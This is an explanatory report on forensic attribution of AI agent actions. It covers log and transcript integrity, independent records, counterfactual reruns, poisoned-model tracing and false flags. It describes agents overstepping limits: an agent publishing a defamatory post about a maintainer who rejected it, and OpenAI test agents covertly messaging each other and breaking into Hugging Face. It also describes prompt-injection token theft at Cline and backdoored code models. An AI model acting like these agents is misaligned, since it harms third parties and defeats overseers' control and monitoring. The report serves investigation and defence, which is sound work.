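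The simplest remedy is to keep the original commits after a merge, because each still has its own author and message. Martian Software suggests collecting the labels from all the squashed commits into the final one. The final commit would then show that an agent took part, but not which lines it wrote. Neither method helps if the agent left no marker.

### Accounts that several users share

Even a complete log may name an account that several people or agents use. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) documents a project in which AI agents helped translate a theorem from quantum computing theory into a form a computer can check. By 24 June 2026, accounts named after agents had made 464 of the repository's 2,778 commits, and another 324 commits listed an agent as co-author.

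Those 788 commits are 28.4% of the total. Early in the project, agents running on developers' computers used whatever Git credentials they found there and left no marker. The project set up separate identities and markers only later. Agents therefore made an unknown number of the other 1,990 commits, and Git does not show which ones.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example of the same problem. A firm's mail gateway shows four emails with attachments from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route it does not log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao leaves the sender undecided until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the program that connected, identifies it.

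Giving each agent its own identity removes much of this uncertainty. Zhao's sample log has separate fields for the agent and the user it acts for. If Petra Lang's agent had run under its own account on the build server, the settings file would have belonged to that account, not hers. When several copies of an agent run at once, each session needs its own identifier, because a name like `nightly-agent` does not show which copy acted.

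Short-lived credentials, such as Sigstore's certificates, narrow the search further. If an access token works for ten minutes and the log records its identifier, an investigator has ten minutes of activity to examine. A thief who copies the credential can use it only briefly. But someone who can start the automated job or log in as the agent will receive a genuine credential, and an intruder inside a running process can keep requesting new ones.

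### Transcripts within the agent's reach

The Claude Code transcript that M. Brandt used and the OpenClaw transcripts that Gruber and Hilgert studied were all in the user's home folder. An agent that can run shell commands under that user's account can usually edit the record of those commands, but not a log on another machine.

A transcript may be incomplete even if nobody edits it later, because the program that runs the agent controls what gets recorded. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting that program. Three kept append-only logs, which accept new entries but don't allow changes to existing ones, though the same program wrote them.

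SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, lost parts of its transcripts without any tampering. When a model's reply contained several tool calls, the program rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections for this or one other reason left gaps in 19 of 28 runs, but the transcripts still looked complete.

Careful reading doesn't reliably expose such problems. Dai and colleagues took 115 transcripts and made a copy of each with one item removed, changed or invented. They showed the originals and copies, one at a time, to AI models and people and asked whether each transcript had been altered. The last column is a likelihood ratio calculated from the published rates.

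| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Originals called altered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | about 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | about 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | about 2 |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% | about 4 |

Sonnet 5 accepted 51% of the altered copies and 95% of the originals, so its approval only cuts the odds of tampering roughly in half. Its warnings are still worth following up.

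Approvals recorded by an agent's program have the same weakness. In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's chat window logs that a user confirmed an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has none on file for that email. The log shows only that the window registered a confirmation under the user's account.

### What a hash chain protects

Many systems try to make logs trustworthy with a hash chain like the one that links Git commits:

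```
h1 = hash(entry 1)
h2 = hash(h1 + entry 2)
h3 = hash(h2 + entry 3)
```

If someone changes only entry 2, `h2` and `h3` no longer match. But a person who controls the whole log can change entry 2 and recompute both hashes. Deleting entry 3 requires no recomputing, because the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI agents' work on genome design, acknowledges both limits. Its remedy is to have an outside party keep the latest hash and the number of entries.

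That outside copy can take several forms. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a service that runs on a different machine from the agent and logs every decision to allow or refuse a tool call. Operators can regularly store the log's latest hash in storage that can't be altered, or in a public transparency log. The best-known public log, Certificate Transparency, is a list anyone can check of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that if the operator also runs the append-only log, outsiders still have to trust the operator.

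Entries can be false even if their hash has been published. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, another coding agent, and then made the program falsify its transcript as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs because the program had computed the hashes from the false text.

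A chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines hash chains with public anchoring, states that completeness is not one of its goals. Zhao proves that no method that reads only the log can determine whether such an event occurred. Suppose an agent's log lists three emails, all approved. The agent may have sent only those three, or it may also have sent a fourth without approval and left it out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so it cannot establish that every email had approval.

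Zhao's argument also applies to unexplained files. A trustworthy record of a single write is enough to implicate the agent, but a transcript with no write to `settings.json` doesn't clear the agent unless some other record would have shown the write and doesn't.

### A second record from outside the program

Dai and colleagues tested what such an independent record can add. They used a process that the agent's program could not control to log every request to the model, every reply, every process the agent started and every file it changed. They then compared this log with the transcript to identify events missing from the transcript and transcript entries with no match in the log, which had been invented or altered.

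The comparison detected all 28 falsified aider runs. In a stricter test, the researchers finalized the rules before a model from another company produced the transcripts. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and reported no invented material in 84 unaltered transcripts. It reported omissions in 15 of the 84, but these were real gaps that SWE-agent had left.

The rules have to be adapted to each transcript format, because programs legitimately add some text of their own. In an earlier test, 37 of 115 unaltered transcripts raised a false alarm under the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand. After they added more exceptions, only one did.

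A log of the model's traffic is not enough by itself. In one experiment, researchers changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the transcript, so the traffic log contained the same false result. The process log exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because it had recorded the exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. It did not store the program's output, so it would miss a false statement that left the exit code unchanged.

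Whoever runs the outside log could also rewrite it, but the log can be checked against the model provider's stored copies of the calls. In the stricter test, the provider's copies of all 708 calls matched the log exactly.

The tasks in these experiments lasted seven minutes at most, and the outside logs took up nearly three times as much space as the transcripts. For a single file, a smaller log may be enough, such as the operating-system log that Brandt used.

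### Asking the model

An investigator can also ask a model whether it wrote the file, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 give little reason to rely on the answer. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested whether ten models could tell if they had generated various texts. Most scored below 90%, the score a model would get by always answering no. Some claimed texts they had not written. When asked which of the ten had written a 100-word text, five never named themselves.

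The results for code were similar. In *Style, Not Self*, five models each read solutions to programming problems one at a time and judged whether they had written them. A third of the solutions were the model's own. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on its own code and on other models' code, was between 49% and 58%, where guessing gives 50%.

When a model had to pick its own solution from a pair, it usually chose the longer one. Models that write long programs therefore seemed to recognise their own work, while DeepSeek-V3, which writes short ones, did worse than chance. In another task, an early prompt listed the possible authors in the same order as their solutions, and most models scored 86–99% from that order alone.

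The largest models may do better on code, but even a correct answer identifies only the model, which thousands of sessions may be using.

Models may have another way to recognise their own output during a session. For *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted words that a model had not chosen into its reply. They found that models can tell intended from unintended output by checking the text against their earlier internal activity. A new session that receives only the unexplained file has no earlier activity to check it against.

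A model's explanation of why it acted, like its recorded reasoning, may leave out cues that influenced it. A model that relies on a transcript can also repeat the transcript's errors. Sonnet 5 was the model behind the falsified aider runs. When Dai and colleagues later gave it the 14 transcripts with an invented sentence and asked what had happened, it quoted the sentence as the agent's own report every time. When they asked directly whether the transcripts were faithful, it rejected all 14, but it also rejected 5 of 13 faithful ones.

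### A valid signature from a compromised process

Suppose the nightly job from the first section has all these protections. It has its own identity, uses ten-minute credentials and signs its commits, while a separate machine logs everything it does and publishes the latest hash. If the stranger's bug report leads it to add a dangerous `settings.json`, every check still passes, and the signature and the log both correctly show that the nightly job made the change.

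A compromised process can still produce valid signatures. Short-lived credentials don't prevent this, because the job obtains them in the normal way. An attacker who can influence the workflow doesn't need to forge its identity, though Attested Delivery is right that an attacker cannot forge it by editing a commit message.

A separate approval gives some protection if it covers the exact content. In Zhao's example, the firm's policy requires a person to approve each email's recipient and the hash of its attachment, and a server outside the agent's control records the approval. A project could require the same for each commit's hash. The compromised job could then sign its change but not approve it. A person might still approve the change without understanding it, and Zhao notes that no record can show what the approver understood.

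Once a team knows that a process was compromised, it can also use the process's signatures to find and review every change the process signed after the compromise began. To date the start of the compromise, investigators have to work out when an outsider's instructions first reached the process.

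## Whose instructions lay behind the change

A log can show that an agent wrote `settings.json` without showing why. The agent may have carried out its operator's request, or decided on its own to write the file as part of another task. It may have followed an instruction that a stranger planted in something it read. Its model may have learned the behaviour from poisoned training data, meaning examples that somebody planted to teach it. Or an outsider with stolen access may have instructed the agent.

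The remedy depends on whose instructions lay behind the change. Revoking a token leaves a planted instruction in place, and a poisoned model stays poisoned even if the instruction is deleted.

| What set the agent off | Evidence to expect | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Its operator | A typed request, standing instruction or scheduled job that asks for the change or something close to it | A complete transcript with no such request, or instructions that forbid the change |
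| Its own choice of means | A legitimate task that the change helps to finish, often after an obstacle; reruns of the task sometimes produce the same change | The change does nothing for the task, or appears only when the agent has read one particular text |
| Injected text | An instruction in a web page, file or bug report that the agent read before it acted | The agent acted before reading the text, or acts the same way without it |
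| A poisoned model | The same unsafe output in unrelated sessions whenever a certain cue appears, with no instruction in the context to explain it | Models with different training data do the same in the same context |
| An outsider using stolen access | A login or use of a token that matches no authorised person or job | Every action matches an authorised session, and the credential had stopped working by then |

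More than one row can apply. An outsider may use injected text to steal a token and then use the token directly. An operator's vague standing instructions may make an agent more likely to choose a bad way to do its task.

### The MJ Rathbun case

An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun had a GitHub account dating from 31 January 2026, according to the Longterm Wiki. On 10 February the agent offered a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the pull request because the project had reserved that task for human newcomers. The agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and replied with a link to it.

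Outsiders had little trouble recognising an agent. Willison (2026) called the pull request clearly AI-generated and noticed a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on the account's profile, a theme associated with OpenClaw. Shambaugh then collected the account's public activity. His Shamblog series, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reports that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack on him appeared eight hours into that period.

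No person types at even intervals for 59 hours, so the pattern is strong evidence against a human posing as an agent. It barely helps establish whether the operator ordered the attack, because an agent given a one-line order would have left the same pattern as one given none. The likelihood ratio between those two explanations is therefore about 1. The speed of the research and the machine-like prose have the same limitation.

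The agent's statements did not help establish whose instructions lay behind the change. In one comment it wrote that its operator had told it, only after the incident, to stop arguing with maintainers, but it also seemed to claim that it had deployed itself.

Shambaugh asked whoever ran the agent to come forward, anonymously if necessary, and to prove ownership by posting a unique key on one of its accounts. He also asked for the history of `SOUL.md`, the text file in which OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality and standing instructions. About a week after the attack, the operator published an anonymous statement on the agent's blog. The post is good evidence that whoever wrote it controlled the agent's accounts, but not of anything that happened the week before.

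The operator described a "social experiment" in which the agent would find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine and wrote its own scheduled reminders. The operator sent it short messages, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they responded to the first complaints only by advising the agent to act more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes that the operator never explained why the agent kept running for six days afterwards.

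The operator also published `SOUL.md`, which describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructs it to have strong opinions and not to back down when it is right. The file doesn't mention Shambaugh or call for attacks on anyone, and it forbids being "an asshole". If it is genuine, it makes an aggressive response to rejection more likely without ordering one.

It is also unclear who wrote those lines, because the file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it. Some lines contain spelling mistakes that suggest a person, while others read like a model's work. The operator claimed not to know when two of the more combative lines had appeared. The published copy may also differ from the one in use on the day of the attack. A second copy, in a post by the agent, lacks the last few lines but otherwise matches the published one. However, the operator could have written both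 copies.

In a post on The Shamblog about the operator's statement, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had pretended to be an agent. Much of his evidence bears only on the last possibility. To separate the first two, he relied on weaker signs, namely that the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which is odd for a troll, and that the operator eventually came forward. However, an anonymous operator has good reason to play down their own part.

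The claims that the operator neither ordered nor reviewed the post, and the wording of the messages, therefore rest on the operator's word. They could have been checked against OpenClaw's session transcript, but Shambaugh had only the logs of public activity on GitHub. The operator had also switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent did. One of those providers may still have had a record of the request that produced the post.

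### Injected text and a stolen token at Cline

On 17 February 2026 somebody used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent. The package went to npm, a public registry from which developers install software, and anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the maintainers' account of how they investigated.

They first compared the package, version 2.3.0, with the previous release. The main program's SHA-256 hash was identical, and the only differences were a new version number and a command to install OpenClaw. They then checked every release since 21 December, when the suspected weakness entered the project. Each version of Cline's editor extensions matched a tag in the Git history and an authorised run of the publishing job. They also compared the files in the npm packages from the original period of exposure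 with the source code at the corresponding commit. Version 2.3.0 was the only unauthorised release they found. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

The maintainers tried to revoke all their publishing tokens on 9 February, but they deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working. The npm page they checked misled them by showing no active tokens. An investigator who trusted that page would have ruled out the true explanation.

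How the token got out is less certain. Cline had an AI agent that read incoming bug reports and could run commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could file a report. The security researcher Adnan Khan, who wrote *Clinejection* as adnanthekhan, had warned the maintainers on 1 January that an instruction planted in a report's title could lead to the theft of their publishing credentials. They acted only when he made the warning public on 9 February.

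Khan found failures in the project's nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February. In several of them, a routine clean-up step had failed without any output, which is very rare in normal use and typical of one attack tool. He concluded that somebody had tampered with the job, but said it was unclear whether they had got in through the bug-report agent. On 10 February he received an anonymous email whose sender claimed to have working credentials for Cline.

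File comparisons and release records support the conclusion that an outsider used a stolen token. The failed jobs make earlier tampering likely. Injected text is the most obvious way in, but neither Khan nor Rizwan identifies a bug report that contained the instruction, and Rizwan describes only what an attacker "could" have done. Nobody has publicly named the person who published the package. It is also unclear whether that person sent the email.

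Khan tested the suspected route in a copy of Cline's repository, and Claude ran the planted command in every attempt. This shows that the attack could work, as the explanation requires. To show that it happened, someone would have to find the text among the agent's inputs from December or January.

### Testing a suspected cause by rerunning the session

When investigators have found a suspicious text among an agent's inputs, they still need to know whether it made a difference. Agents read many instructions that they ignore. A test of cause has four steps:

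1. Confirm from the transcript that the agent read the text before it made the change.
2. On an isolated machine, restore the session to the moment just before the agent read it, with the same model, files and earlier conversation.
3. Let the agent continue several times with the text in place, and several times with harmless text of similar length instead.
4. Compare how often it makes the change under each condition.

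The test needs repeating because the same agent can act differently from one run to the next. Suppose the nightly job writes `settings.json` in three of five runs with the stranger's bug report and in one of five without it. If the report had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 26% of the time. Five against none would arise by chance only once in 252 times. With 50 runs per condition, the same proportions, 30 against 10, would be convincing.

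Reading the transcript and picking the most likely cause is unreliable. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message with a planted demand for a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund looks like the cause, but that step only carries out a decision the agent made one step earlier. According to the paper, the best accuracy at finding the responsible step on Who&When, a benchmark of failed agent runs, is about 14%.

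Several methods from 2026 rerun the agent instead. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step, reruns the steps that follow, and treats the replaced step as responsible if the outcome changes. Where it cannot rerun the later steps, it predicts their results, which is weaker evidence because the prediction may be wrong.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) adds a control. It replays the recorded actions up to the step in question and checks that every result matches the original byte for byte. Then it replaces one action and lets the same agent continue five times. It also restores the original action at the same point and lets the agent continue five times from there:

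```
causal repair = success rate after the replacement
              - success rate after the original action
```

The second term is a control, needed because an agent that failed once may succeed on a second try with nothing changed. If four of five runs succeed after the replacement and two of five succeed after the original action, the replacement's estimated effect is 40 percentage points, not 80.

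*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that researchers should not make claims about the influence of an agent's history without running such a counterfactual, and finds few studies that meet this standard. One study it criticises had a language model assign causes to more than 3,100 runs without resuming any of them. The paper also discusses Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 cases in which researchers replayed a run exactly and then inserted one error. Researchers can use such a collection to measure how often a method finds the right step, but only for errors inserted one at a time.

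For injected text, the choice of comparison matters as much as the number of runs. The useful comparison keeps the operator's original request and removes only the stranger's text. Deleting the request will probably also stop the agent from writing the file, because it will have nothing to do, so these tests would count both the request and the stranger's text as causes. *AttriGuard* (2026), which describes a defence against prompt injection, makes the same distinction between tool calls that the user's task justifies and calls driven by something the agent read. It warns against judging by plausibility, which is easy to manipulate. For example, an attacker can present a dangerous setting as a necessary part of the repair.

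A rerun can also make a text look irrelevant when it did contribute. If the stranger planted the instruction in two files, removing one copy changes nothing, because the agent still reads the other. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes a method that tests for this by measuring an event's effect in combination with others. An investigator with two suspect files would need to rerun the agent with both files, with each alone and with neither.

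The main practical obstacle is restoring the session. According to the survey, text history cannot reproduce hidden state, irreversible operations or outside services that have since changed, so somebody must have saved a snapshot of the environment. In the MJ Rathbun case, researchers could give the published `SOUL.md` to a fresh agent, reject its code a hundred times and count how often it responds with an attack. This would show whether such a file can produce an attack without anyone ordering it. The test would be weaker evidence about the original event, because researchers would not have the agent's memory or the exact version of the file, or know which model wrote the post.

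### Tracing a poisoned model with CodeTracer

Removing text from a session will not expose a cause that lies in the model itself. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) studies models that suggest code as a developer types. In the attack it describes, someone plants examples in public repositories and a company uses them for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The model then suggests insecure code whenever a certain cue appears. The paper's tool, CodeTracer, starts from one bad suggestion and looks for the training files that led the model to make it.

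It has three stages:

1. **Fingerprint.** A general-purpose language model, GPT-4.1 by default, reads the prompt and the bad suggestion. It writes a structured summary of the unsafe behaviour that does not depend on details such as variable names.
2. **Narrowing.** A second model converts the bad code and each function in the training files into vectors. CodeTracer gives each file the score of its most similar function and keeps the 500 highest-scoring files.
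3. **Attribution.** GPT-4.1 compares each of the 500 with the fingerprint and answers yes or no to whether it shows the same unsafe behaviour.

Gao and colleagues tested eight attacks on three kinds of insecure code, such as code that switches off the check that a website is genuine. In most tests they hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. The tracing method CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while most of the ten other methods missed more than half. The attacks initially worked on 17% to 89% of the targeted prompts. Removing the files CodeTracer flagged cut this to 3% or less, which is evidence that those files caused the attacks to work. Each trace took about 47 seconds and cost about $0.33.

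The paper rounds CodeTracer's false positive rate to 0.00, but its published counts show that in the tests with 20 poisoned files, CodeTracer also flagged between 25 and 72 clean ones. Only about 22% to 44% of the flagged files were poisoned. Only 500 files reach the third stage, so the false positive rate could not have exceeded about 0.6% even if GPT-4.1 had flagged all of them. GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged roughly 5% to 15% of the clean files that reached that stage.

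Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* notes that the three unsafe patterns are common in ordinary software, so a low rate of false alarms means little unless the clean files include code that resembles the poisoned kind. Gao and colleagues drew their clean files at random from public Python projects, so the sample should contain such code about as often as those projects do. A company whose code often switches off the website check, perhaps for internal testing, could get many more false alarms. The third stage checks whether a file is unsafe in the same way, and a careless programmer's file may well match.

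A flag from CodeTracer is a reason to look into where a file came from, but it doesn't prove that anyone planted it. Investigators would still need the file's repository history to find out who added the code and when. They would also need the training files, which usually only the company that trained the model has. A developer who finds a strange settings file while using an agent such as Claude Code can't run this test. The researchers assume from the start that poisoning caused the bad suggestion and leave tracing the behaviour of agents to future work.

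### False flags

An attacker may plant evidence so that investigators blame somebody else. The simplest way is to claim to be an agent. In late February 2026 a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked automated jobs in at least seven repositories. StepSecurity quotes its profile, which describes an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5". The account's owner could have typed anything there, so the profile can't confirm that Claude took part, though the provider's usage logs might.

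Investigators linked the account to another through records that its owner could not rewrite. About five hours before the main campaign, an account called MegaGame10418 had opened a malicious pull request at the security scanner Trivy. A Trivy maintainer, citing the project's audit log, said that the same attacker was probably behind both. Boost Security's *MegaGame10418* reports that the company's researchers recovered the deleted change from a surviving copy of the repository. Their monitoring also showed that MegaGame10418 had tried the same technique a month earlier on another company's test repository. This earlier attempt is weaker evidence of a link, because two other accounts attacked the test repository on the same day and Boost Security suspects that it was a public training exercise. Different people may therefore have used the same technique.

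The tool used can also point to the wrong person. The failed clean-up steps at Cline were typical of a program that Khan had written and published, and he knew about the weakness weeks before the maintainers acted. An investigator who looked only at the tool and at who knew of the flaw might have suspected him. In an update quoted by the AI Incident Database, Khan denies testing on Cline's own repository and says he used a copy. Because the tool was public, its traces identify the program but hardly narrow down who ran it.

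An attacker may copy a programmer's style as part of the deception. ramimac (2026) reports in *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* that the attacker who forged a Trivy maintainer's name in March also copied one of that maintainer's earlier contributions. A style comparison would have found a good match, because much of the text was the maintainer's own. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that CodeTracer can also be deceived, since somebody could submit a made-up report of a bad suggestion and lead the tool to an innocent programmer's file. They recommend that a person review reports first.

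AI may make false flags easier to create. Joe Saunders, head of RunSafe Security, argues in IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution* that convincing ones used to take considerable expertise, and that AI can help attackers copy another group's style, language or choice of infrastructure. He gives no figures, so it is unclear how much more common false flags have become.

The best protection is to ask who could have produced each trace. Suppose an intruder in Petra Lang's account writes the settings file by hand, then files a bug report with a planted instruction so that her agent appears to have obeyed a stranger. The intruder can edit the transcript on Lang's machine to match. But GitHub records when the report arrived, and if that was 22:20, its instruction can't have caused a file that the server logged at 22:14.

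## How the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion was traced to OpenAI's agents

Evidence of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion was split between Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face had records of what the intruder did on its machines but could not tell from them who was behind the commands. OpenAI had transcripts of the agents that issued the commands, though its staff did not know that the agents had broken into another company. The companies connected the two sets of evidence on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, because OpenAI had found some exposed credentials and wanted Hugging Face to replace them.

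### What Hugging Face could tell on 16 July

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it had already concluded that an autonomous agent system carried it out from start to finish. Its analysts had found thousands of actions spread across many short-lived sandboxes (isolated environments for running code), and control channels that kept moving between public web services. The attacker's software also appeared to be built on a program for automated security research. These findings were good evidence that agents had generated the commands, but they did not identify the model or the operator.

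The company thought the model might be either a hosted one that somebody had jailbroken (tricked into ignoring its safety rules) or an open-weight one with no restrictions. Both possibilities were wrong, because the agents ran on OpenAI's own models, in a test for which OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards. The company had considered people misusing a model but not a developer testing one. A closed-world test of authorship fails in the same way when the true author isn't among the candidates. The company's guess about security research was close, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills.

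### From a customer's enquiry to a match

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the enquiry under 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The report's date is probably more reliable, because the report explicitly places the enquiry on the day after the announcement.

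On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages to agents during tests. Staff traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The alert concerned a separate series of attacks, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems, and nothing about it pointed to Hugging Face.

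A single storage account at an outside company, which the report calls Organization 1, linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's investigators found the account by analysing a file that agents had left with the company. The agents had been keeping tools, stolen credentials and other data in the account, which belonged to one of Organization 1's users, whose credential had leaked onto the internet.

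On 20 July the investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from that account. When they contacted Hugging Face, it said it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the break-in. It had also come across the same storage account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably involved and told Hugging Face. The public still knew only that an unidentified "AI agent framework" was involved, as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that day. OpenAI made the attribution public on 21 July.

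Some files in the storage account were publicly accessible, so OpenAI had to take them down quickly, but it saved copies first. Without those copies, it would have lost the credentials that prompted the call, and the match would not have been possible.

### How much the three matches prove

Each of the three matches has an innocent explanation when considered alone.

| Match | What it shows alone | Innocent explanation |
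|---|---|---|
| Two credentials from OpenAI's preserved files were ones that Hugging Face had already replaced | Whoever stored the files held the same credentials as the Hugging Face intruder | Two unrelated parties found the same leaked credentials |
| OpenAI's Artifactory hostname appeared in Hugging Face's investigation | The server had some connection with activity at Hugging Face | OpenAI was a customer and had ordinary reasons to connect |
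| The same storage account appeared in both investigations | Both incidents involved the same hiding place | Two unrelated intruders found the same leaked login |

The credential match is limited evidence, because possessing a leaked token does not show that someone took part in the July attack. On 10 July one of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, where anyone could have found them. OpenAI's agents had also used exposed Hugging Face tokens in May, during work that OpenAI considers unrelated to the intrusion.

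Credentials stolen from inside Hugging Face's systems would be stronger evidence, but some of those leaked as well. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article by threat-intelligence researchers, describes two public repositories in which the agents stored tools and stolen data. One file contained a cloud credential that was still valid when the agents uploaded it, and any visitor could have copied it. OpenAI was rightly cautious in its report, saying that the credential match made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

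The matches are much stronger evidence together because each innocent explanation accounts for only one of them. Ordinary customer traffic could explain the hostname, but not credentials hidden in a storage account that the Hugging Face intruder had also used. Two strangers might find the same leaked token, but they would be unlikely to also choose the same third party's storage account, and that coincidence would still not explain the hostname.

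As an illustration, if two unrelated incidents would produce each of these matches one time in 20, three independent matches would occur together one time in 8,000. But the credentials and the storage account are not independent matches, because OpenAI found the credentials in that account, so anyone who had used it might have had both. Counting those two as one match raises the chance to one in 400, which still makes coincidence a poor explanation.

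The three matches show that the companies were looking at the same operation, but not who was running it. In principle, somebody who found the public files in the storage account could have taken credentials from them and learned about OpenAI's server, then attacked Hugging Face independently. An outsider might also have taken control of OpenAI's agents. The agents' session transcripts show that the agents were running the operation, because they record the agents planning and carrying out the attack.

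### Why two earlier alerts did not lead to attribution

OpenAI's monitoring had flagged ExploitGym agents twice before the break-in. On 27 June a tool detected a port sweep, a search for services that a machine can reach over the network. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory to post messages to each other and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

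The agents continued, and on 4 July their traffic knocked Artifactory offline. An alert the next day led responders to an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control. The responders took the server down, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked further use of the flaw. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July on a fresh copy of the server, and by the next day agents had found a new way to leave each other messages.

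Both alerts came before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, so they could not have identified the intruder. But they could have helped OpenAI recognise its own agents in the announcement of 16 July, which described an autonomous swarm that seemed to use security-research software. The responders had treated both events as internal problems to fix. OpenAI says the leaders of incident response did not know about the message board or its significance. Around 26 May, an internal team had seen an agent use an earlier board and reach the internet without permission. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

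Hugging Face's announcement also listed no hostnames or accounts that OpenAI could look for in its own logs. If Hugging Face had found the Artifactory hostname by 17 July and included it in a private reply to OpenAI's enquiry, OpenAI might have recognised its own server three days earlier.

### From one agent to about 700

Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. It covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to the long extracts skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613.

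Most victims could not produce such a record from their own logs. The agents had taken over a code sandbox belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company, and used it as a base. While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from that sandbox. Its analysts decrypted most of the agents' payloads and matched the actions against the company's own records. Because of the sandbox logs, the reconstruction begins two days before the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers.

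The timeline still described a single agent driven by several OpenAI models, which was a reasonable reading of the evidence Hugging Face had. The agents worked through the same base and shared tools and credentials, so commands from many sessions could look like the work of one persistent intruder.

OpenAI's transcripts made it possible to separate the sessions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

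The board was a folder in Artifactory's cache, and the agents wrote messages by creating directories named with the message text. OpenAI supplied a copy of the folder and about 1,300 session transcripts. Wijk and colleagues traced messages back to the agents that had written and read them. To check coverage, they drew 100 random messages and looked for the action that had created each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also believe that the transcripts contain only a little over 90% of those agents' activity on the board, because some transcripts have gaps or end early.

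The figure of 700 depends on what counts as participation. Wijk and colleagues used AI classifiers to sort the agents' activity, and an agent could count as a participant even if it joined only briefly. The finding that hundreds took part is more certain than the exact number. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

### Which model did what

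OpenAI's description of the models also changed. On 21 July it blamed GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model, and "an even more capable pre-release model", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The August report calls the second model an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's summary from the same month, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says this model primarily drove the incident and was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

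Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. They can't rule out a small contribution from other models. OpenAI attributes the main series of break-ins to the research model but also lists separate acts by GPT-5.6 agents. One ran code on a different Hugging Face server by repeating a technique another agent had found. Another used a credential it had taken from the message board to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

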